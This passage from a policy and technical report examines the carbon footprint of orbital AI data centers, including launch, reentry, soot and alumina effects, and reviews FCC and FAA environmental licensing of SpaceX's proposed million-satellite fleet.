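| Battery | 20.0 | 58.8 | 45.8 |
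| Total | 34.0 | 66.3 | 52.1 |

The battery makes orbit look worse. It stores 4 kilowatt-hours, weighs 15 kg and lasts 5,000 cycles, so it delivers 20,000 kilowatt-hours in total. Making it emits 400 kg of CO2e, or 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, and launching it on Falcon 9 and burning it up on reentry add about 39 grams per kilowatt-hour. The program adds the battery's full figure to the panels' figure, as if every kilowatt-hour passed through the battery.

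That is far too much for a dawn-dusk orbit, where a satellite is almost never in shadow. Feilden and colleagues chose this orbit for Starcloud partly because it avoids "significant battery storage". Without the battery, power in orbit would have a much lower carbon intensity than the ground's 34 grams.

The advantage is smaller than the table suggests, though, because Ohs and colleagues assume that panels in orbit convert all the sunlight that reaches them, 1,367 watts per square meter, into electricity. With the 22% efficiency that Starcloud assumes, the same formulas give about 26 grams per kilowatt-hour on Falcon 9 and 21 on Starship, still without a battery.

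The calculation also favors the ground panels by assuming they work at full output day and night, while a typical American solar farm averages 24% of full output. But it assumes they last only five years, and ground panels often last 25. These two errors nearly cancel out, so 34 grams is a reasonable figure for a well-built solar site with batteries.

Finally, the program adds the computer. For a 28-watt processor weighing 100 grams, the total comes to 283 micrograms of CO2e per second on the ground, 566 in orbit with Falcon 9 (2.0 times as much) and 445 in orbit with Starship (1.6 times). For memory chips the difference is only about 10%, because most of their emissions come from manufacturing. The model leaves out radiators and the satellite's structure, which would add to the orbital totals.

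Ohs and colleagues also found a case where processing data in orbit can emit less carbon than processing it on the ground. A satellite that photographs Earth can discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest down. Emissions are lower if this removes about half its data and the satellite would otherwise have to relay all of it through another satellite. The saving doesn't apply to most AI work, where the questions come from the ground and the answers go back there.

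### The tenfold penalty

Scientific American reported the Saarland result as an order of magnitude higher emissions in orbit, and Impakter's *Data centres in space* repeats the claim. The Saarland paper's abstract still says "up to an order of magnitude more", but the largest increase in its results for full use is the factor of two for processors launched on Falcon 9.

Ohs and colleagues have revised their paper. The current version cites a document retrieved in February 2026, but some older figures seem to remain. The method section still gives 178.8 kg of CO2e per kilogram for Falcon 9 and 135.0 for Starship, while the reported results follow only from 51.7 and 34.4. A later study that reproduced the original program used about 173 and 135. With 173, the formulas give a fivefold penalty for a busy processor and a sevenfold penalty for an idle one, which is much closer to the wording of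 the abstract.

The high figures come mainly from reentry. Ohs and colleagues assume that each kilogram of spacecraft produces 0.4 kg of nitrogen oxides, which they convert to 119.2 kg of CO2e, or 298 kg per kilogram of nitrogen oxides. The UN climate panel formerly used 298 for nitrous oxide, a different gas that stays in the air for over a century. *Environmental life cycle assessment of reusable launch vehicle fleets* (Dominguez Calabuig, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses 114 for nitrogen oxides at airliner cruising altitude and 8.5 near the ground. A mix-up between the two gases could explain why the first version counted nitrogen oxides so heavily, though the paper gives no reason for the change in its numbers.

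So the tenfold figure is out of date as a summary of this paper. The twofold figure applies to a computer that needs a large battery in orbit and could have run on solar power on the ground.

### AI servers

Ohs and colleagues modeled a small general-purpose processor. In *Orbital AI Computing* (2026), Sarwar, Jiang and Chen applied the same method to AI hardware, using the older launch figures. They compared a DGX H100 server, which weighs 130 kg and draws 10.2 kilowatts, with the Jetson AGX Orin, a 60-watt AI computer that weighs under a kilogram.

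Sarwar and colleagues estimate the carbon intensity of power in orbit for the DGX at 198 grams per kilowatt-hour with Falcon 9 and 162 with Starship. For the Jetson, the figures are 266 and 216. The ground figure is 34 in every case. They criticize the original program for leaving out data centers that run on grid power, but their own ground figure still assumes solar panels and batteries.

Their five-year totals seem too high. Running a DGX constantly for five years takes 446,760 kilowatt-hours. At 0.198 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that produces about 88,400 kg, but their total for Falcon 9 is 133,558 kg. The remaining 45,200 kg is almost exactly twice their 22,554 kg figure for launching the server and burning it up. Making the chips accounts for less than 100 kg. The same doubling appears in the Starship result and both Jetson results.

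They therefore seem to have counted the server's launch and reentry twice. Counting them once would lower the DGX total on Falcon 9 to about 111,000 kg, or 7.3 times the ground figure instead of 8.8. Updating the launch and power figures matters more. With those behind Ohs's present results, a DGX in orbit would emit about 2.4 times as much as one on the ground if launched on Falcon 9, and 1.8 times as much if launched on Starship.

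The ground power source matters even more. Including the apparent double count, the DGX in orbit emits 299 grams for each kilowatt-hour it uses. That looks nearly nine times worse than a server on the ground running on solar power, but it is about level with one on the US grid. An average kilowatt-hour from that grid emits about 308 grams, based on figures in an article from the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy.

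### Claims of large savings

Advocates usually compare orbit with gas power. Bargatin and colleagues, who propose a design with computers strung along a tether, estimate that launching one 2-kilowatt node would emit 630 kg of carbon dioxide on Falcon 9 or 330 kg on Starship. Running the node on gas power for a year would emit roughly 8,000 kg, at half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. By these estimates, avoiding gas power would offset the launch emissions in less than a month.

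The estimate counts only the carbon dioxide in the rocket's exhaust. Bargatin and colleagues say that propellant production, methane leaks and water vapor released at high altitude would add to the climate impact. The node is also extremely light, at 5 kg per kilowatt. At the 20 kg per kilowatt used in the one-gigawatt example, launch emissions would be four times as high, but the satellite would still offset them within four months. The estimate is a good argument that exhaust carbon dioxide alone won't determine whether orbital data centers have a smaller climate impact than those on the ground.

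In NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says that only the launch will harm the environment and that orbit will then save "10x" the carbon dioxide over the data center's life. The article includes no calculation. Johnston was more cautious in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, saying that emissions could "in theory" be significantly lower than those of typical gas-powered data centers, even with the launches included.

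Starcloud's white paper has no carbon account either. It relies on ASCEND, a feasibility study funded by the European Commission, and says the study concluded that orbital data centers will significantly reduce greenhouse gas emissions. But according to Thales Alenia Space (2024), the satellite manufacturer that led the project, significant reductions would require a launcher "ten times less emissive" over its whole life cycle. The white paper's summary omits this condition.

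Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the carbon calculations, calls this condition a real feat for the European space industry. In *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?*, it attributes more than 70% of the orbital data center's footprint to getting it into orbit, including building the rockets and making their propellants. At exactly 70%, a launcher with a tenth of the emissions would cut the whole footprint by 63%. Carbone 4 left out the exhaust's effects in the upper atmosphere, so even that launcher might not be clean enough.

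The Carbon Trust's *Data centres in space* argues the other side, calling the launch of AI data centers "climate madness". It estimates that a 5-gigawatt data center would need at least 2,000 Starship flights, ten times Starcloud's figure. The estimate assumes 65,000 tonnes of servers and three times that mass in other equipment, or about 52 kg per kilowatt in total, close to Turyshev's example cluster. At 3,500 tonnes of CO2e per flight, which the article attributes to NASA, 2,000 launches would emit 7 million tonnes.

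The same article puts the emissions from running the data center on the US grid at 13.5 million tonnes a year. Avoiding those emissions would offset the emissions from the launches in about six months, yet the article concludes that the savings wouldn't come close to doing so within a chip's expected life of one to three years. That conclusion holds only if the comparison is with a grid whose emissions are close to zero, like those in the Nordic countries.

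Impakter also reports that researchers at NTU Singapore found that orbital data centers could become carbon-neutral within years. It attributes the conflict with the Saarland result to differences in which emissions each team counted. That explains a large part of the conflict, but emissions estimates for the same rocket also vary enormously.

### What one Starship flight emits

Burning Starship's roughly 1,030 tonnes of methane produces about 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Andrew Wilson, a space sustainability researcher at Glasgow Caledonian University, estimates a flight's total emissions at 76,000 tonnes of CO2e, according to *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*. The same figure appeared earlier in *How environmentally friendly is SpaceX's Starship?*.

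| Estimate | Tonnes of CO2e per flight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ohs and colleagues, "green" methane | 2,400 | Propellant and a share of building the rocket |
| Methane combustion | 2,800 | Carbon dioxide from the exhaust |
| NASA figure in the Carbon Trust article | 3,500 | Launch |
| Ohs and colleagues, ordinary methane | 30,400 | Propellant |
| Wilson | 76,000 | Not broken down |
| Factors from Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues, applied to Starship | about 83,000 | Supplying the propellant, plus exhaust including soot |

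The lowest figure is based on methane with a footprint of 0.5 kg of CO2e per kilogram. Ohs and colleagues say it's unclear whether Starship could use such fuel. For ordinary methane they use 28 kg, which is roughly the warming effect of a kilogram released unburned. Burning a kilogram produces less than 3 kg of carbon dioxide, so 30,400 tonnes is too high for the fuel in a normal flight unless supplying that fuel causes very large emissions.

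Wilson's figure includes much more than combustion, and the study with Dominguez Calabuig suggests that the rest includes emissions from supplying the propellants. It estimates that supplying a kilogram of liquid methane emits 10.8 kg of CO2e, and a kilogram of liquid oxygen 8.1 kg. These figures cover everything up to loading the rocket. At those rates, supplying Starship's propellants, which include about 3,870 tonnes of oxygen, would emit some 42,500 tonnes of CO2e.

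The exhaust adds about the same amount. Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues give emissions for a European methane engine that produces 4.7 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant, and they count each gram of soot as 1,166 grams of CO2e, a value for airliners. Applying these figures to Starship gives 27,000 tonnes of CO2e for the soot and 14,000 for the other exhaust gases, including some unburned methane. The total of 83,000 tonnes is close to Wilson's figure, so he may have used a similar method.

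Both halves could be too high for Starship. The European engine drives its pumps in the same sooty way as Falcon 9's engines, and Starship's should be cleaner. The oxygen figure also looks high. Making liquid oxygen in a large plant usually takes less than a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, which would emit about half a kilogram of CO2e even with gas power. Ohs and colleagues use 0.41 kg, a twentieth of the other team's figure. Starship carries nearly four times as much oxygen as methane, so the choice of oxygen figure changes the result by about 30,000 tonnes a flight.

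Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues also give lower figures for production alone, 3.6 kg for methane and 1.2 kg for oxygen. Adding these to the carbon dioxide from combustion gives about 11,000 tonnes per flight, which seems a sensible middle estimate for a busy launch site, provided the engines emit little soot.

### One gigawatt over five years

The one-gigawatt example needs 200 Starship flights to put its 20,000 tonnes in orbit. Launching and burning up the satellites would emit about 0.7 million tonnes of CO2e, using Ohs's figure of 34.4 kg of CO2e per kilogram put in orbit. By Wilson's figure, the launches alone would emit 15.2 million tonnes.

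Manufacturing the solar panels for orbit also produces emissions. Ohs and colleagues use 615 kg of CO2e per kilowatt of panels, which adds 0.6 million tonnes. The actual figure could be somewhat lower because sunlight is stronger in space, or higher if the satellites need specially made panels.

A one-gigawatt data center on the ground uses 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours over five years. Powering it with solar panels and batteries would emit 1.5 million tonnes, at 34 grams per kilowatt-hour. The US grid would emit 13.5 million tonnes at today's intensity, and gas power would emit 21.9 million at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The last three columns of the table divide the orbital total by each of these three emissions totals.

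| Launch estimate | Orbital total, million tonnes | Compared with solar and batteries | Compared with the US grid | Compared with gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohs and colleagues, including reentry | 1.3 | 0.9 times | 0.10 times | 0.06 times |
| Middle estimate, 11,000 tonnes per flight | 2.8 | 1.9 times | 0.21 times | 0.13 times |
| Wilson | 15.8 | 11 times | 1.2 times | 0.7 times |

The carbon comparison for the same satellites depends on the launch figure and on how the ground data center is powered. Orbit emits a seventeenth as much as the ground with Ohs's launch figure and a gas-powered data center, but eleven times as much with Wilson's figure and a solar-powered one. Starcloud's tenfold saving is therefore possible, but only with a low launch figure and gas power on the ground.

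A launch would have to emit less than about 4,500 tonnes for an orbital data center to have a smaller carbon footprint than one on the ground powered by solar panels and batteries. The limit rises to about 64,000 tonnes if the ground data center uses the US grid, and to about 106,000 if it uses gas. Wilson's estimate falls between the grid and gas limits.

Whether orbit emits less than gas can also depend on the satellites' weight. At Turyshev's 49 kg per kilowatt, the example would take 490 flights and emit 38 million tonnes using Wilson's figure, far more than gas. Starcloud expects to launch 5 gigawatts in fewer than 200 flights, or about 40 per gigawatt. At that rate, the example would emit only 3.6 million tonnes even using Wilson's figure, a sixth of the emissions from gas.

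The comparison also depends on how heavily the computers are used. Nearly all of the orbital emissions occur whether or not anyone uses the satellites. If the satellites replaced ground servers that answer users' requests and average 36% of full power, running those servers on gas power would emit 7.9 million tonnes instead of 21.9 million. Orbit would still emit less than gas on the middle estimate, but twice as much on Wilson's.

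None of these totals includes emissions from making the computers or building a ground data center. The chips should have similar footprints in either place, unless the operator has to launch extra ones to make up for failures. Counting the concrete and steel in a ground data center would favor orbit. Sarwar and colleagues estimate that the server parts they left out, such as the chassis and power supply, could add 20% to 30% to the small manufacturing emissions they did count.

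The lighter version of SpaceX's million satellites, at 2 tonnes each, would increase both sides of the comparison a hundredfold. The ratios would stay the same, but the absolute amounts would become important. Its 4,000 launches a year would emit about 45 million tonnes of CO2e on the middle estimate and 300 million on Wilson's. The higher figure is somewhat less than the United Kingdom's annual emissions.

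### Soot, alumina and ozone

CO2e works best for gases that mix through the whole atmosphere and stay there for years. Soot is gone within a few years, and its effect depends on where the rocket releases it. Anyone preparing a carbon account therefore has to choose a conversion factor for soot, and that choice can affect the total more than everything else in the account.

Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues tried counting each kilogram of soot released at high altitude as 1.6 million kg of CO2e over 100 years, compared with 900 kg for soot released near the ground. They concluded that earlier life-cycle studies may have underestimated the climate effect of rockets by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They also found that fleets burning hydrogen, which leaves no soot, had a carbon footprint two to eight times lower than a methane fleet's.

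With that factor, even very clean engines would undo the carbon savings from orbit. If Starship emitted a hundredth of the European engine's soot and burned two-thirds of its propellant above the lower edge of the stratosphere, each flight would count as about 250,000 tonnes of CO2e from soot alone. Two hundred flights would come to 49 million tonnes, more than twice the emissions from five years of gas power.

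The factor of 1.6 million makes high-altitude soot nearly 1,800 times as potent as soot emitted at ground level. If it were 540 times as potent, as Barker's team found, the same flights would count as about 15 million tonnes. If the soot slightly cools the surface, as Barker says, adding it to a total for warming would be misleading.

Alumina is even harder to convert to CO2e. Ohs and colleagues leave it out because they know of no accepted conversion and don't want to exaggerate its effect. Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues try 279,000 kg of CO2e per kilogram. At that rate, burning up the example's satellites would count as at least 600 million tonnes, nearly 30 times the emissions from the gas power. But the 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year in Maloney's simulation would count as 2.8 billion tonnes, which is hard to reconcile with the small changes in heating the team reported. Estimates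 differ even on whether alumina warms or cools the planet.

Ozone loss has no CO2e value of its own. Ohs's total includes the warming caused by nitrogen oxides from reentry, but not the extra ultraviolet light that reaches the ground after they destroy ozone. A full life-cycle assessment can avoid this omission by giving a separate score for each kind of damage, as *Space Sustainability* describes. Dominguez Calabuig and colleagues, for instance, score water and land use alongside warming.

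## What government licensing reviews have examined

On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites. According to Marcia Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the agency ruled that any effects on the environment or astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses rocket launches, does review environmental effects, but mostly those near each launch site. Neither agency has assessed how the whole fleet's launches and reentries would affect the ozone layer.

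### How the two agencies divide the work

The FCC licenses satellites because they need radio frequencies, and it also enforces rules on orbital debris. The FAA licenses launches and the return of spacecraft designed to come back largely intact, such as Starship's upper stage. A satellite that burns up at the end of its life needs no FAA reentry license. The FAA also reviews what a rocket is carrying, but it excludes matters that the FCC regulates. Neither agency therefore reviews the metal and nitrogen oxides released when old satellites burn up.

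The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, applies to both. Before an agency takes a "major Federal action", it must find out whether the action would significantly affect the environment. A categorical exclusion lets the agency proceed without a study if that type of action normally has no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, which examines them in detail and compares alternatives.

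NEPA doesn't stop an agency from approving a harmful project once it has studied the harm. A review might still have given scientists information they lack, such as what SpaceX's satellites will be made of.

### The FAA's Starship reviews

In 2022, the FAA completed an environmental assessment that covered five orbital Starship launches a year from Texas. Later reviews covered many more:

| Launch site | Starship launches per year | Review |
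|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | FAA environmental assessment, 2025 |
| Cape Canaveral, pad 37 | 76 | Air Force impact statement, 2025 |
| Kennedy Space Center, pad 39A | 44 | FAA impact statement, 2026 |

KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reported the approval for pad 39A at about the time the FCC took up SpaceX's application. The three sites together could launch 145 Starships a year, enough to maintain three of the one-gigawatt data centers in the example. SpaceX's million satellites would need about 4,000 launches a year even if each satellite weighed 2 tonnes, so these reviews cover less than 4% of those launches.

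The licensing reviews cover noise, wildlife, water, road and beach closures, and air quality. For air quality, the FAA counts only exhaust released below 3,000 feet (about 900 meters), because emissions above that height have little effect on the air people breathe. Starship burns roughly a tenth of its propellant before passing 3,000 feet, less than half a minute after liftoff. The limit makes sense for smog, but it leaves out all the exhaust that enters the stratosphere. The 2022 assessment also estimated greenhouse gas emissions, but that total doesn't measure the effect of soot on ozone.

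An approved review does not guarantee that launches will avoid damage, even near the ground. Ten months after the 2022 assessment, wreckage from the first Starship test flight landed in a state park that is home to endangered species and started a fire, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The environmental cost of putting data centers in space*. Texas regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency found that SpaceX had repeatedly violated the Clean Water Act.

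The FAA may soon review less, because it has proposed waiving some legal requirements for commercial spaceflight. The Center for Space Environmentalism, an advocacy group, filed comments on the proposal in August (*FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites*, 2026).

### How the FCC excluded satellites

Since 1986, the FCC has not required detailed environmental studies of satellites by default, according to Pirate Wires, a technology news site. The agency excluded nearly everything it licensed, on the grounds that these actions had no significant effect "individually and cumulatively", and listed exceptions in its rules.

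The FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that changed this system, describes the exceptions, which make sense for radio towers but don't mention the upper atmosphere. They include building in a wilderness area, threatening endangered species, filling wetlands, exposing people to too much radio energy and putting high-intensity white lights in residential neighborhoods.

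Anyone who thought a satellite system needed closer environmental review could petition the FCC. If its staff agreed that the system "may have a significant environmental impact", the applicant had to prepare an environmental assessment. Viasat, a satellite internet company, tried this in 2020, when its competitor SpaceX wanted to lower the orbits of its Starlink satellites. Viasat later sued and lost because it lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, so the court didn't decide whether the FCC should have studied the environmental effects. DarkSky, a nonprofit that campaigns against light pollution, challenged the second generation of Starlink in court and also lost.

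In a 2022 report on satellite licensing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC had not adequately documented why the exclusion should apply to large constellations, which almost no one was planning in 1986. GAO recommended that the FCC examine whether such constellations normally affect the environment, review the exclusion regularly and explain publicly what would count as an exceptional case. The FCC agreed with the recommendations.

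In August 2025, the FCC proposed removing space operations from the scope of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and it voted to do so on 30 September 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). Under the draft order, launching, deploying and operating satellites are not major federal actions. The change also ended the option to petition for an exception, since exceptions can be made only for activities the law covers.

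The FCC still has debris rules, and in July 2026 it added a requirement that operators share tracking data, as part of an overhaul meant to speed up licensing (FCC, 2026). Crowding in orbit is therefore the one major objection to these fleets that the FCC still examines.

### SpaceX's application

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC (2026) gave the public until 6 March to comment. According to Fast Company Middle East, SpaceX claimed in its application that the project would have no meaningful environmental impact.

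Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) argued in *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026) that the FCC had to study the effects first. One of the three people who wrote the filing was formerly the top lawyer at the White House council that helps agencies apply NEPA. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, asked for a technical review of launch rates, reentry pollution and the effects on astronomy. The American Astronomical Society raised similar concerns.

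SpaceX answered on 16 March. According to PEER (2026), the company argued that even if NEPA applied, the effects wouldn't justify so much as an environmental assessment. The Center for Space Environmentalism quotes SpaceX as calling the environmental concerns "baseless fearmongering".

Part of the dispute was over where the effects occur. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to exclude decisions whose effects are entirely outside US jurisdiction. PEER replied that an activity outside the country can still have effects inside it. That reading seems more natural here, since a thinner ozone layer would affect people in the United States, and Starship launches from Texas and Florida.

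Another argument for the exemption is harder to dismiss. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (Neal, 2026) that the FCC's role in licensing satellites is limited to communications. On this view, the agency decides who may use a frequency, and rocket soot is someone else's responsibility. But the FCC already regulates debris, which has little to do with radio. And if SpaceX's claimed savings of grid power and water are relevant to the decision, pollution seems relevant too.

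In their July petition, Earthjustice and other groups asked for a programmatic environmental impact statement, a single study of several related projects. It would cover all the proposed data center fleets, compare alternatives and look for ways to reduce the harm. In late August, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) described the question as new to the FCC. The agency voted to exempt space operations five weeks later.

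### The approval and the challenges to it

The FCC set deadlines for what SpaceX now calls Starmind. The company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it launched only as fast as the deadlines require, it would add 500,000 satellites in the last two years. At 2 tonnes each, that would take 5,000 Starship flights a year, not counting replacements. Spreading the launches evenly over the 14 years would take about 1,400 flights a year, still roughly ten times the number in the three Starship reviews.

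So far, the FCC has approved only one of these applications, SpaceX's. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that by 7 December, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision. The decision's file number indicates that FCC staff issued it on the commissioners' behalf, so opponents would normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before going to court.

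A court challenge would be difficult. Opponents would first have to persuade a court that NEPA applies to satellite licenses. If they succeeded, they would still face the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County* that judges should give agencies wide latitude in deciding how much to study under NEPA. The Court also said an agency need not consider the effects of separate projects, and the FCC could argue that rocket launches and other companies' fleets are separate projects.

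A smaller case may also test the exemption. In August, environmental groups asked the FCC to reverse its approval of Reflect Orbital's test satellite, which would direct sunlight at places on the ground, according to Scripps News' *Environmental groups ask the FCC to withdraw approval for sunlight-on-demand satellite* (2026). Pirate Wires expects the new rule to weaken the groups' case.

### Whether a review should come first

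A senior FCC official told Pirate Wires that opponents want to trap the space economy "under multi-year environmental review". The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that people have used NEPA lawsuits to delay projects until the developers gave up. The Viasat case gives this argument some support, because Viasat was using environmental law against a competitor.

The cost figures are less convincing. The FCC's draft cites a study that estimates the cost of complying with the old environmental and historic preservation rules at $2.2 billion over ten years, and the wider economic loss at $7.5 billion or more. The study was for CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, and covers costs to mobile phone companies, mostly for towers and antennas. The figures provide almost no evidence about costs for satellites, which rarely had to go through a review.

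The 2023 amendments also limit the delay by normally giving an agency one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement, though it can extend either deadline. A two-year study begun when the groups petitioned in July 2026 would have ended in mid-2028, about when SpaceX hopes to start launching the fleet. Lawsuits could have added to the delay, so ITIF's objection still has some force. But SpaceX has until 2033 to launch its first satellite under the license, which leaves ample time for a study.

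Scientific uncertainty is a more serious objection. Another 2022 GAO report said that the effects of launch and reentry emissions were poorly understood and that it wasn't yet clear whether anyone needed to reduce them. An impact statement written now would rely on the incomplete models that scientists already use.

The FCC's old rules required an assessment for any project that "may" have a significant environmental impact. Even a very rough estimate of a 2% to 4% ozone loss from SpaceX's full fleet meets that standard. The case for studying all the fleets together is also strong, because the ozone layer responds to their combined pollution. If each fleet were studied separately, several companies with 50,000 satellites each could truthfully say that their own contribution was small.

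### Ozone and space treaties

Four of the nine companies on the Secure World Foundation's list of orbital data center projects are not American, so a US review alone would not cover the whole industry. International law does little to make up for this.

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of listed chemicals, which do not include soot, alumina, nitrogen oxides or the hydrogen chloride from solid rockets. Rockets and reentering satellites create these substances as by-products, so a limit on production would not suit them well even if countries agreed to list them. The protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, is broader. It obliges countries to take appropriate measures against human activities that are likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer, and it names nitrogen oxides among the substances to study, but it sets no limits on emissions.

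The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorize and supervise that work. It also requires them to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth", but only those caused by bringing in extraterrestrial matter, so it doesn't clearly cover aluminum from satellites made on Earth. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. This works when a fuel tank falls on a house, but a person with skin cancer would struggle to prove which country's satellites had thinned the ozone layer.

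The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, comes closest to covering this pollution. Satellite and launch companies would have to calculate and report the environmental footprint of their activities, from manufacturing to disposal, but the Act would not cap it. The rules would also apply to foreign companies that offer space services in the EU, which could include SpaceX. How much the reports revealed about effects on the ozone layer would depend on the calculation method, and as the carbon accounts show, there is no agreed way to count soot or alumina released at high altitude.
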